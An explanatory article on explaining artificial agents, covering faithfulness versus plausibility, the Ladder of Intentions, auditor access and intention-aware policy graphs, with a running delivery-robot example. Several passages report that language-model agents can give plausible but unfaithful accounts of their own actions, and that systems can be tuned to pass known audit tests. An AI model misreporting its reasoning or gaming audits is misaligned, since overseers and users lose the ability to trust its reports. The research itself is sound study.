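# Explaining artificial agents from outside and from within: external and reflexive approaches and their drawbacks

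## What it means to explain an agent from outside or from within

An artificial agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts in it over time, usually towards goals, such as a warehouse robot, a program that plays a video game or a software assistant that books flights. It picks an action in a given state by a rule called its policy, which a programmer may write or a training process may produce. People who use, repair or regulate agents often need to know why one of them acted as it did, and *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) calls research on this problem explainable agency. Broadly, the explanation can come from an external explainer, which is a separate system that studies the agent, or from a reflexive explainer, which is an agent that accounts for its own behaviour using reasons it represents or reports.

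A hypothetical delivery robot is carrying a parcel along a pavement, and its battery is running low. At a junction, the customer's house is straight ahead and the robot's charger is to the right. The robot turns right, and the customer, who has been following the parcel on a map, asks why.

The explainer is whoever or whatever answers, the explainee is the customer, and the explanandum, the thing to explain, is the right turn. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) uses these terms for software systems in general and defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of an explanandum, in a given context and for a given goal. The customer's goal is mostly to find out when the parcel will come, while a maintenance engineer who asks about the same turn may want to know whether the robot heads for its charger too early.

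*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from the social sciences. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that such questions carry a contrast (here, why the robot turned right instead of going straight on). On this view, giving the customer the robot's complete sensor log would not be an explanation. Miller calls extracting and displaying a causal chain "causal attribution", and expects an explainer to also select the causes that matter to the explainee and communicate them. A justification differs from an explanation because it argues that a decision was good. For example, "A robot with a flat battery delivers nothing" justifies the turn even if a wiring fault caused it.

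### Who explains, and when the agent became explainable

Leue and colleagues distinguish the system that explains from the system being explained, though the two can be the same. In their running example, a smart coffee machine fails to fill an order, and a phone app later tells the user that the machine was still cleaning itself, so the app is the explaining system and the machine is the explained one. They define a system as self-explainable exactly when it is explainable and is also the system that does the explaining.

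Where a system ends is partly a matter of choice, though. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies and defined self-explainability more loosely, as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. They interpret "runtime" broadly to include a message that appears while the robot is turning, an answer at the customer's door some minutes later, and an analysis after a week of late parcels. They also interpret "self" broadly, so a higher-level component outside the agent's core may do the explaining and count as a module of the extended system. Even so, only 24 of the 105 studies qualified, and many of those were mostly conceptual.

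Suppose the depot runs software that watches the whole fleet and texts customers about delays. By Leue and colleagues' definition, the robot does not explain itself, because the depot software is a different system. If the boundary includes both the robot and the depot, as Beyer and colleagues allow, the same text message is a self-explanation. For someone who relies on the message, what the depot software reads matters more than where the boundary lies. If it reads the goal that the robot's controller was acting on, it has the information the robot itself would have used, but if it only tracks the robot's position, its explanation is a guess, much as the customer's would be.

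Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, classify explanations on roughly this basis, which they call the source. They describe a continuum between two extremes. In post-hoc rationalisation, the explainer has no more information than any other observer. In an introspective explanation, the information comes from the same process that produced the decision and keeps the symbolic meaning it had there. A tool that inspects some of a neural network's internal signals falls somewhere in the middle, because it uses the network's own representations, but those particular signals may not have driven the decision.

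Who explains an agent is a separate question from when the agent became explainable, although writers often conflate the two. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) call a method intrinsic if it makes the agent interpretable or self-explanatory while its policy is being designed or trained, and post-hoc if it analyses an existing policy. *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents trained by reward, gives decision trees and policies written as short programs as intrinsic examples. Post-hoc methods let the agent keep an opaque neural network, typically for performance, and use a separate technique to explain it afterwards.

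Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations, here with four differently built versions of the delivery robot.

| | Intrinsic: designers or training made the agent explainable | Post-hoc: the explanation comes from analysing an existing agent or a past action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent explains | A BDI agent, which stores explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans it is committed to), reports the goal that was active when it turned: recharge | A language model controls the robot; asked afterwards why it turned right, it writes a reason |
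| Another system or a person explains | An engineer reads the robot's decision-tree policy and finds the branch "battery low: go to charger" | A separate program watches many trips and builds a policy graph, a map of simplified states and actions with probabilities counted from behaviour |

A reflexive explainer is usually intrinsic, like the BDI agent, and an external explainer is usually post-hoc, like the program that builds the policy graph. The other two combinations, reflexive post-hoc and external intrinsic, cause most of the confusion.

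With the decision tree, the engineer can trace the exact path from the battery reading to the turn. But the tree is not an explanation addressed to anyone, and a customer given a diagram of it would still have to work out the answer. Beyer and colleagues therefore class a bare tree as interpretable, and accept a tree-based system as self-explainable only if it also has a component that composes explanations for someone. They also found papers that describe surrogates (simpler models that imitate an agent) as "self-explanatory", meaning only that people can understand the model unaided.

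The language model, by contrast, answers the customer fluently and in the first person, but nothing in its design ensures that the answer draws on whatever produced the turn. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates a self-explanation by the same process as any other output, without access to information about how it reached its decision. If they are right, a first-person answer from such a robot can be post-hoc rationalisation in Sheh and Monteath's sense, even though the robot is explaining itself.

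Both "post-hoc" and "external" have other meanings in the literature. Leue and colleagues call an explanation "post-hoc" based only on timing, if it comes after the event. A BDI robot that answers a customer ten minutes later by reading out its stored goal gives a post-hoc explanation in their sense, but an intrinsic one in the sense of the table. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning systems, calls an explanation external whenever a system offers it to other agents or people, and internal when the system builds it to help its own reasoning. In that sense, the robot's report of its goal to the customer is an external explanation.

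### Four types of agent

How an agent picks its actions largely settles what there is to read inside it. Four types of agent differ on this point.

BDI agents and planners decide using explicit symbols. A BDI agent selects plans that suit its stored beliefs and goals, and a planner searches a model of the world for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Sado, Loo and colleagues call such agents deliberative in *Explainable Goal-driven Agents and Robots* (2023). In a robot of this type, "battery low" and "recharge" are entries that a programmer can look up.

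A reinforcement learning agent learns its policy by trial and error, as training favours the actions that led to reward. The policy is usually stored in the weights of a neural network. Sado and colleagues class the common model-free type of agent as reactive, because it responds to its current situation without a model of the world. A robot of this type may turn right without containing anything that corresponds to the word "charger".

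In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions, working through observations, reasoning steps and calls to outside tools, as *From Features to Actions* (2026) describes. The agent produces a lot of readable text, some of which looks like reasons for its actions.

Hybrids combine these designs, for instance by putting a neural network or a language model inside a BDI agent. In some hybrids that *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) reviews, the explicit BDI part selects and verifies what the agent executes.

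When an agent combines machine learning with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, its intentions can become unreadable to people. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, finds several designs that represent intentions as embeddings, which are lists of numbers inside a neural network. A delivery robot built this way has an "intention" in its designer's diagram, but nobody can simply read it out as "recharge". If an explicit BDI component still controls the robot, its record of goals and commitments can explain why the robot adopted a plan, though perhaps not why a language model proposed that plan. Montese suggests that it may not always be possible to explain an agent reliably, because language models learn to predict the next token, which in Montese's view limits how reliably anyone can trace a cause from their inputs to their outputs.

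### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the customer receives the answer "I turned right because a van was blocking the pavement ahead" when there was no van. The answer is still clear and relevant, and most people would accept it.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what produced the behaviour, and plausible to the extent that it convinces its audience. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two, often without saying which they meant to achieve. The distinction is now standard, but faithfulness is still hard to establish. Nobody can directly observe the process that an explanation should match, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validity of these tests as an open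 problem.

The van story is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be too detailed to use. As Sheh and Monteath point out, any program on a deterministic computer can in principle explain itself by dumping its memory at every instruction, and one can print every weight and activation of a neural network. Such a record is as faithful as possible, but no one can use it except on trivial problems.

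An explanation can be faithful even when the decision was a bad one. If a broken sensor reported five per cent charge when the battery was full, then "the battery reading was five per cent" is a faithful explanation of a mistaken turn, and a technician can learn from it to check the sensor. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about language models, which can give a wrong answer and an accurate account of how they reached it.

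An explanation can fit an agent's behaviour and still be wrong about the process that produced it. Sheh and Monteath compare the problem to drawing a curve through data points, since any number of explanations fit a finite set of decisions but only one matches the process behind them. If the robot starts each day fully charged and runs low at about four in the afternoon, "it goes to the charger when the battery is low" and "it goes to the charger after four o'clock" may fit a month of observations equally well. An external explainer that sees only behaviour has to find or arrange a case that distinguishes them, such as a robot with a full battery at five o'clock. Sheh and Monteath argue that, in general, probing more cases is the only way to learn where a post-hoc rationalisation departs from the real decision process.

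A reflexive explainer avoids this difficulty only if its report comes from the process that chose the action. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking before anyone trusts it. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which many language-processing networks weight parts of their input. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Even the BDI robot could mislead in this way. Suppose "recharge" was its active goal at the junction, but a separate collision-avoidance routine made it swerve right before any plan took effect. The robot would report its goal accurately, even though the collision-avoidance routine caused the turn.

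Plausibility and faithfulness can conflict, partly because people need short answers and real decision processes are long. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a similar tension between reliability (whether an explanation is factually correct and consistent with the agent's behaviour) and interpretability (whether the receiver can understand and use it). They note that the most reliable explanation of a complex model might be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the most interpretable might be a simplified and possibly misleading description.

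Developers add a further pressure when they train or select explainers for approval. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a component that learns to write explanations from examples people have written. It learns what a good explanation looks like, but nothing in that training ties its output to the decision it is supposed to explain. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that demand for user-friendly interfaces similarly pushes language models towards explanations that satisfy users, possibly at the expense of accuracy. User ratings will not reveal the problem. The questionnaire in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), for example, includes statements that an explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail and seems complete. These are sensible measures of usefulness, but the story about the van could score well on all of them.

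Some writers hold that plausibility should sometimes take priority over faithfulness. Miller observes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause when the aim is to build trust or to get someone to act in a beneficial way. Sheh and Monteath suggest that when a service robot's behaviour surprises its user, it may be better to offer an explanation the user will accept, provided it fits the robot's behaviour wherever the user is likely to see it. For forensic and compliance work, however, they require the true reason, because investigators need it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe another case where the true reason matters, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to show how the model reasoned. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome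 in this case.

Allowing service robots to give unfaithful explanations is harder to defend than it looks, because it assumes that someone knows in advance what people will do with the answer. A customer who is told that the robot turned because of a van may walk out to move it, or complain to the council. If the robot actually turned because someone had set its charging threshold far too high, the customer was also the first person who could have noticed the mistake. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who want explanations that people can act on, conclude that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

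An explanation need not be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", since every explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses something. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular agent and task, or for a particular region of its inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. "The battery was low" leaves out nearly everything that happened inside the robot, but it is enough for a customer waiting for a parcel if the low reading did cause the turn. An engineer deciding whether to change the charging threshold needs to know the reading, the threshold and how the robot weighed the remaining distance to the house.

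## Settling which question is asked and what can be observed

The customer and the engineer want to know different things when they ask "why", so it helps to write out the full question before choosing a method and to check whether the available evidence could answer it.

### Kinds of question

The table gives six kinds of question that people ask about an agent's behaviour, with an invented answer to each.

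| Kind of question | Asked about the delivery robot | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | What made it turn? | The battery reading, and not the traffic |
| What was the action for? | What was it trying to do? | Reach the charger |
| Why not the alternative? | Why didn't it deliver my parcel first? | It had 12 per cent charge, and going to the house and then back to the charger takes 15 |
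| Why did this goal take priority? | Why did charging matter more than a late parcel? | Its designers ranked a flat battery as worse than a late delivery |
| Why did the agent believe what it did? | Why did it expect to run out? | Its sensor reported 12 per cent, and earlier trips up that hill had used a lot of charge |
| What will it do next? | Is it still coming? | Yes, after about 40 minutes of charging |

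An answer to one of these questions may not help with another. "The battery reading was 12 per cent" identifies the input, but a robot could respond to a low battery by slowing down or by calling the depot, so the customer can't learn from the reading alone what the turn was for. Which facts are relevant also depends on the alternative being considered. If the engineer wants to know why the robot turned right instead of left, where there is a second charger, the distance to the customer's house is irrelevant.

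Questions about purpose need the extra assumption that the agent has purposes in some useful sense. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention for AI systems, assuming that the system can be understood as using a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way. Roughly, this means the agent should keep choosing actions that suit its goal when circumstances change. If someone moves the charger to the left of the junction, and the robot has the new map but still turns right, "to reach the charger" was probably the wrong explanation of why it turned right. The paper leaves unclear how far language models meet this assumption.

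### The Ladder of Intentions

*Ladder of intentions* (Gimenez-Abalos, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for asking such questions in the same way about agents with very different designs. The framework divides whatever determines an action into statements, which are pieces of information, and procedures, which use the statements to produce something.

The first rung, S₁, holds percepts, such as "the battery is at 12 per cent". Any statement that refers to statements on one rung belongs at least one rung higher. "Turning right here when the battery is low leads to the charger" refers to percepts and an action, so it goes on S₂. A rule about when reaching the charger should come before delivering would go on S₃.

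Each procedure is the product of the procedure above it. The action, I₀, comes from applying the policy, I₁, to the percepts, and the policy comes from applying a further procedure, I₂, to the statements on the second rung:

I₀ = I₁(S₁), I₁ = I₂(S₂), and in general Iₙ = Iₙ₊₁(Sₙ₊₁).

The chain ends at a fixed procedure, and the only explanation left is that the designers programmed it that way. When an agent learns, lower levels also influence higher ones, because the learning algorithm turns experience at a lower level into new statements at a higher one. For example, after many trips the robot may have a better estimate of how much charge it uses on the hill.

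The same three questions apply at every level:

- What was this procedure for? The answer is the procedure above it, which plays the part of a desire.
- Which beliefs made it seem a good way to achieve that? The answer is the relevant statements on the rung above.
- Why did the agent hold a particular belief? The answer is the experience on the rung below, together with the algorithm that turned it into a belief.

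The Q-learning agent uses reinforcement learning and stores a number for each action in each state. Voyager is a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs.

| | Q-learning robot | BDI robot | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-rung statements | Position, battery reading, reward | Current percepts | State of the game, error messages |
| Policy | Usually take the action with the highest value | The plan it has adopted | The program that the language model wrote |
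| Second-rung statements | The learned values | The library of plans | Feedback on how to change the program |
| What sets the policy | The rule that turns values into choices | A reasoner with "recharge" as its goal | The language model, with a task to solve |
| Third-rung statements | How often to explore | Which goal comes first in which situation | What the agent should attempt next |

In the Q-learning robot, the value Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each move the robot updates the estimate:

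Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the robot just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose turning right at the junction has a value of 0.7 and going straight has a value of 0.4. The robot turned right because 0.7 is larger, and the 0.7 came from the rewards that followed earlier right turns. No entry in its table refers to a charger. Q-learning agents also commonly take some actions at random to find out what happens. If this turn was one of them, the true answer to "what was it for?" is exploration.

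The BDI robot is easier to question because its plans list the beliefs that an explanation should mention. In the model from *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025), a plan consists of a triggering event, a condition on the robot's beliefs and a sequence of steps. The robot adopts the plan when the event occurs and its beliefs satisfy the condition.

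A programmer can read Voyager's program to find out why the character walked left, but the reason the language model wrote that program lies inside a neural network. The Ladder identifies which component to examine, but it cannot make that component readable. It is also less useful for an agent whose policy never changes, because the higher rungs then describe things that stay fixed for the agent's whole life, and the divisions between them become somewhat arbitrary.

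Questions about priority have proved the hardest to answer from outside. Gimenez-Abalos (2024), describing an earlier version of the ladder in *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, reported that an external explainer could answer "What do you intend to do?" for an agent in the cooking game Overcooked and list the steps the agent would take to deliver soup. Explaining why the agent put delivering soup ahead of adding an onion to the pot was still a research target. Two years later Montese described the same question as work in progress, and knew of no method for explaining agents that hold several intentions at once. Part of the difficulty is that an agent may often reach an outcome because it favours that outcome or merely because the outcome is easy to reach. A robot on a one-way path that ends at a charger will nearly always arrive there, whatever its priorities.

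Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) propose a different scheme in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, sorting explanations by how much they describe minds, including other people's. A reactive explanation gives only the immediate inputs ("the battery was low"), and a disposition explanation adds the agent's own goals, beliefs or memories ("it was heading for the charger"). A social explanation adds what the agent took others to intend, as when a robot stops because a cyclist seems about to cross. A cultural explanation adds what others expect of the agent, such as keeping to one side of the pavement. The scheme also includes the meta-explanation, which describes how the agent produced or selected its explanation.

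The two schemes overlap on inputs and goals but suit different uses. Dazeley and colleagues treat other road users separately, which the Ladder does not do. The Ladder traces a goal back to the priorities and experience behind it. The schemes also differ in emphasis on simple learning agents. Dazeley and colleagues see little point in a disposition explanation for an agent with one preset goal, but under the Ladder an engineer can still ask where the learned values came from. The meta-explanation matters most for reflexive explainers, because a customer who doubts the robot's answer needs to know whether it came from a stored goal or from a model trained to sound helpful.

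### Which explanations people want

The best evidence that people want to hear about purposes comes from *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), presented at the CHI conference in 2025. The researchers made 14 animated driving scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above. Fifty-four people each watched seven scenes and wrote answers to four prompts about a blue car. The prompts asked them to describe its actions, explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose), explain how the scene influenced it (mechanism), and describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently (counterfactual). Another 382 people rated the 986 purpose, mechanism and counterfactual explanations. The researchers averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one quality score.

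The purpose prompt produced slightly better-rated explanations than the counterfactual prompt (a coefficient of 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.13). The mechanism prompt did just as well (0.10, from 0.05 to 0.14). The stronger result is that the extent to which an explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, as scored by raters, predicted quality and trust better than any other feature, whichever prompt the writer had answered. People also mentioned purposes without being asked to. Phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to" appeared in 38 per cent of the plain descriptions. Nearly three-quarters of the rated explanations mixed at least two kinds, so a designer need not choose only one.

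Counterfactuals may have done badly partly because writers had to invent changes to the scene, and raters then judged the result as an account of why the car behaved as it did. Earlier experiments with a much simpler system, which decided whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, found that people preferred counterfactuals to mechanistic explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues also told half the writers that the car was self-driving and found no effect on the explanations' quality or references to purpose. However, the raters' questions always called it a self-driving car, so this is mainly evidence about how people write explanations. All participants were in the United States, and the study measured which explanations they liked, so it leaves open whether purpose explanations help anyone predict what a car will do.

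In a smaller survey with seemingly contrary results, Wang and colleagues asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as going to the dishwasher before collecting the cups. Explanations that gave only the robot's high-level goal averaged 1.59 on a five-point scale of usefulness. Those that gave the key contextual factors, meaning the beliefs or conditions behind its current plan, averaged 4.38, and a long list of its current beliefs averaged 3.88. These participants already knew the task, so they learned nothing new from the goal, whereas the raters in the driving study had not been told where the car was going. The delivery customer probably does not know that the robot has gone to recharge, so the goal is worth stating, along with the low battery that made it urgent.

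People do not always want explanations. In the same survey, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. This may help explain the findings of *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had seen videos and written reports of household robots at work. Only 9.8 per cent were why-questions, and people rated these the second least important of 12 categories, at 3.58 out of 5. The largest category, at 21.4 per cent, was about details of what the robot had done. People gave the highest rating, 4.01, to questions about what would happen if something went wrong and how the robot made sure it was acting correctly.

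Most of the robots in that study did their jobs competently, and the researchers would like to add videos of robots making errors. Why-questions might well matter more to people when a robot has made a mistake, such as misrouting a parcel. Still, a robot that can only give reasons would leave most of the study's questions unanswered. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that each category of question needs its own data, such as records of where objects were or a list of what the robot can do. Without such data, a language model answering for the robot may make something up.

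### Grades of access

What an explainer can find out depends on what it can observe. The table lists six grades of access and what each allows in principle, given a good method and enough data.

| The explainer has | It can work out | It cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | What the agent did and how often; rough guesses about its next action | Which inputs mattered, or what the agent believed |
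| Actions and states | Which conditions accompany an action, which outcomes usually follow, and what the agent will probably do in familiar states | Which of two conditions mattered if they always occur together; what the agent itself perceived |
| A simulator it can rerun | Whether changing one input changes the action; what the agent does if its first choice is blocked | How the agent reached its choice; anything the simulator leaves out |
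| Full records | What the agent perceived, and any goals, plans or reasoning text it stored at the time | What it would have done otherwise; whether the stored text drove the action |
| Weights of a neural network | How inputs and internal signals affect the output, when it can run the network on the relevant inputs | What every signal means in human terms; why the developers chose that training |
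| Source code and design documents | Where thresholds, rewards and programmed priorities came from | What happened on a particular day; everything that training produced |

An engineer with a simulator could settle the earlier puzzle of the low battery and the four o'clock habit in one rerun, without waiting for a trip where only one of them is present. The simulator must also restore whatever the robot remembered, or the rerun will differ from the original trip in two ways. For the broken battery sensor, the engineer needs the robot's log instead, because the false reading appears only there.

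These grades are not strictly ordered, since an investigator may have the design documents but not the weights, or the reverse. Research on auditing uses coarser terms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and see outputs, white-box access as full access to the system, including weights and internal signals, and grey-box access as anything in between. It uses "outside-the-box" for information about development and deployment, such as source code, documentation and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access. Because these definitions differ, an audit report should list what the auditors had access to.

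The customer does not have even black-box access. They can watch the robot but cannot put it back at the junction with a full battery.

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum an auditor should have, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and the results match how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues argue that it is not enough, partly because many black-box explanation methods fail to identify which inputs caused an output, and partly because developers who know the tests can adjust the system to pass them. Both can be right, since a test can show accurately what a robot does with a full battery at five o'clock without showing why. The case for more access is therefore stronger when an auditor wants to explain behaviour than when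 they only want to check it.

Developers usually have the most access, but they can lack important information. If nobody logged the battery reading, they cannot recover it, and a company that builds its robot on another firm's language model may never see the model's weights. Users mostly rely on the behaviour they see and what the agent or its app tells them. Outside auditors depend on the access the developer grants. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues found that voluntary audits of leading proprietary systems had mainly used black-box access. They proposed ways to give auditors more access without leaking the model, including an interface for running their own analyses on weights they cannot copy, and secure rooms at the developer's premises.

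A reflexive explainer also has limited access to its own workings. A BDI robot can look up its goals and plans, but it may have no record of why its designers ranked them as they did. A language-model agent can reread the text in its context, including its earlier reasoning, but it cannot read its weights in the same way.

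## Building an explanation from observed behaviour

An explainer that can see an agent's states and actions, but not its code or weights, can still count what the agent does. Hayes and Shah turned this into a method in a 2017 paper on explaining robot controllers. Their policy graph records how often an agent takes each action in each kind of situation, and what tends to happen next. Because the method uses only observed behaviour, the same steps work for a planner, a neural network or a human driver.

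### Building and querying a policy graph

1. Watch the agent over many runs, and record each state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues advise keeping the raw records, because the next step may take several attempts.
2. Choose predicates, which are simple descriptions such as "battery low" or "at the junction". They replace exact coordinates and charge levels, and any two moments with the same descriptions count as the same state.
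3. Count. P(a|s) is the share of visits to state s in which the agent took action a, and it describes the agent's policy. P(s′|s, a) is the share of those cases in which state s′ came next, and it describes how the world responds.
4. Query the graph. To answer "When does it turn right?", find the states where a right turn is likely and list the predicates they share. To answer "Why did it turn right here?", compare this state with similar ones where the agent does something else. To answer "What will it do here with a full battery?", look up that state's probabilities.

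In a constructed example, an engineer watches the delivery robot reach the junction with a low battery 100 times. It turns right in 70 runs and goes straight in 30, so P(right | junction, battery low) is 0.7. If it nearly always goes straight when the battery is full, the explanation derived from the graph for a right turn is "because the battery was low". The engineer can trace every number to particular recordings, so anyone who doubts the 0.7 can check it by watching them.

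### Adding purposes to the graph

The answers so far give the conditions for the turn but not its purpose. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) let the explainee supply possible purposes, which makes the graph an intention-aware policy graph. The explainee guesses a desire, something the agent may be trying to bring about, and the guess is tested against the graph. Formally, a desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire in those states, such as docking when the robot is next to the charger.

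The agent's intention I_d(s) is the probability that, starting from state s, it will reach a state in S_d and take the action a_d there. In a state where the agent cannot yet fulfil the desire, the intention is an average over what the agent might do and what might follow:

I_d(s) = Σₐ P(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) I_d(s′)

The algorithm works backwards from the states where the agent can fulfil the desire. It passes each state's value to the states that lead to it, weighted by the probability of the step, and drops contributions too small to matter.

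Suppose the engineer suspects that the robot may have two desires, to charge before delivering and to deliver before charging, and checks all 100 runs to see which it does first. In a few runs it does neither, for instance because someone picks it up.

| | After turning right | After going straight | At the junction, before the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges first | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.66 |
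| Delivers first | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.275 |

Turning right raises the intention to charge from 0.66 to 0.90 and lowers the intention to deliver from 0.275 to 0.05. These figures support the explanation "It turned right to charge". The engineer can also ask why the robot would have gone straight. According to the graph, going straight raises the chance of delivering to 0.80. Comparing the two answers gives a contrastive explanation.

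Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the explainee decide how high a probability counts as an intention by setting a commitment threshold, C. At 0.5, the graph supports attributing an intention to charge but not to deliver, and at 0.25 it supports attributing both. A lower threshold explains more of the behaviour, but more of the explanations will cite outcomes that never happen.

Once the threshold is set, the graph can be used to answer three questions. The answer to "What do you intend to do?" is every desire above the threshold. The answer to "Why would you take this action?" is the desires that the action makes more likely. It can also be that the action is a gamble, which probably won't help but might, such as buying a lottery ticket to get rich. The answer to "How do you plan to do it?" is a route through the graph that moves at each step to the reachable state with the highest intention.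 This route assumes good luck, so a second version samples random futures and includes those that fail.

The figure of 0.66 depends on both the robot's choices and the street conditions. To separate them, Montese is developing a measure called potential intention, which is the highest probability of fulfilling a desire that the agent could achieve by choosing every action for that purpose. If the turn is the only choice that matters, the potential intention is 0.90 for charging and 0.80 for delivering. The robot could have delivered the parcel almost as easily as it could have charged, so its low intention to deliver comes from its own choices. If roadworks had left only a 0.10 chance of delivering after going straight, the potential intention for delivering would also be 0.10, and a low intention to deliver would reveal little about what the robot was trying to do.

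Potential intention cannot distinguish a robot that chose to go to a charger from one on a one-way path that ends there. In both cases, the robot's intention and potential intention to charge are close to 1. To tell them apart, an explainer would also need the lowest probability of charging that the robot could have brought about. This is 0.10 at the junction but close to 1 on the one-way path, which shows that the robot there had no choice.

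### Trials in a kitchen and on the road

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues score their graphs on two measures. Interpretability is the share of time in which the agent has at least one attributed intention, so the explainer can give a purpose for the agent's behaviour. Reliability is the average probability that the agent goes on to fulfil an attributed intention. Neither measure involves human readers, and the researchers list studies with people as future work.

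Their main test is Overcooked, in which two agents put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving tile. The researchers built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. They guessed that the agents wanted to start filling an empty pot, to add onions to a part-filled one and to serve soup. They set the threshold at 0.5.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning in a divided kitchen, where the two agents must pass items across a counter, gave the best result. The graph made it possible to attribute an intention to it 77 per cent of the time, with a 91 per cent chance of fulfilment. In a cramped kitchen, one agent specialised in cooking and the other in serving. The servers had an attributed intention only about 15 per cent of the time, because they appeared idle for most of each episode. An agent that moved at random also looked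 reliable, because it occasionally reached a state from which even random moves tended to complete the task. It was in such states less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so its low interpretability score showed that this apparent reliability was misleading.

In one state, an agent was holding a dish in front of a finished pot, and its intention to serve soup was 0.505. According to the graph, the agent interacted with the pot because this would raise the chance of serving by an expected 0.08. Its plan was to take the soup, go right, go down and hand it over. The researchers looked into why the intention was barely above half. They found that the agent's partner, which imitated human players, often went for a dish too, and stopped cooking if it got stuck with a dish it could not use. They concluded that the agent was leaving the partner to serve about half the time.

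Stretches with no attributed intention can also be informative. In one run in the divided kitchen, the graph could not explain 80 consecutive steps. The agent had nothing useful to do during those steps, because both pots were full of soup and its partner was not passing over a plate.

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, tried the method on 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from the public nuScenes dataset. They described each moment with 11 predicates, such as speed, position in the lane and whether a pedestrian was ahead. They then listed possible desires, both safe, such as stopping for someone at a crossing, and unsafe, such as ignoring a stop sign. Using the graph, they could attribute at least one intention 75.7 per cent of the time, with a 92.0 per cent chance that it would be fulfilled.

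These figures make the method look better than it is, because most of the attributed intentions were to keep in lane, which a car on an ordinary road does nearly all the time. The intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crossing was present only 1.0 per cent of the time and had an 83.6 per cent chance of being fulfilled. Humans also drove the vehicle, although the paper calls it autonomous. The study therefore shows that the method can handle messy data from real streets, but not that it can explain a self-driving system.

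The graph was quite good at exposing problems in the data. At night, the vehicle never showed an intention to stop at a stop sign or to ignore one. Montese and colleagues suggest that the night drives may have been in places without stop signs, or that the labels may be wrong. In another scene, the graph registered a lane change late, and they traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the dataset's map.

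### Running the graph as an agent

A policy graph can also serve as a surrogate for the original agent by sampling an action from P(a|s) in each state. Other surrogates learn to copy a neural network's outputs, but this one is computed directly from the counts, and anyone can look up why it acts as it does. Gimenez-Abalos proposes using the surrogate to check the graph. If it scores much worse than the original agent, the graph has missed something that the agent relies on.

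The table shows how the surrogate's average score in Overcooked differed from the original agent's for each of four sets of predicates. The original agent was trained to work with the imitation human.

| What the predicates describe | Cramped kitchen (original scored 251) | Divided kitchen (original scored 108) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own item, the pots and the way to each object | 61 lower | 108 lower |
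| The same, plus what the partner is holding | 35 lower | 108 lower |
| The same as the first row, plus where the partner is | 25 lower | 1 higher |
| All of these | 7 lower | 9 higher |

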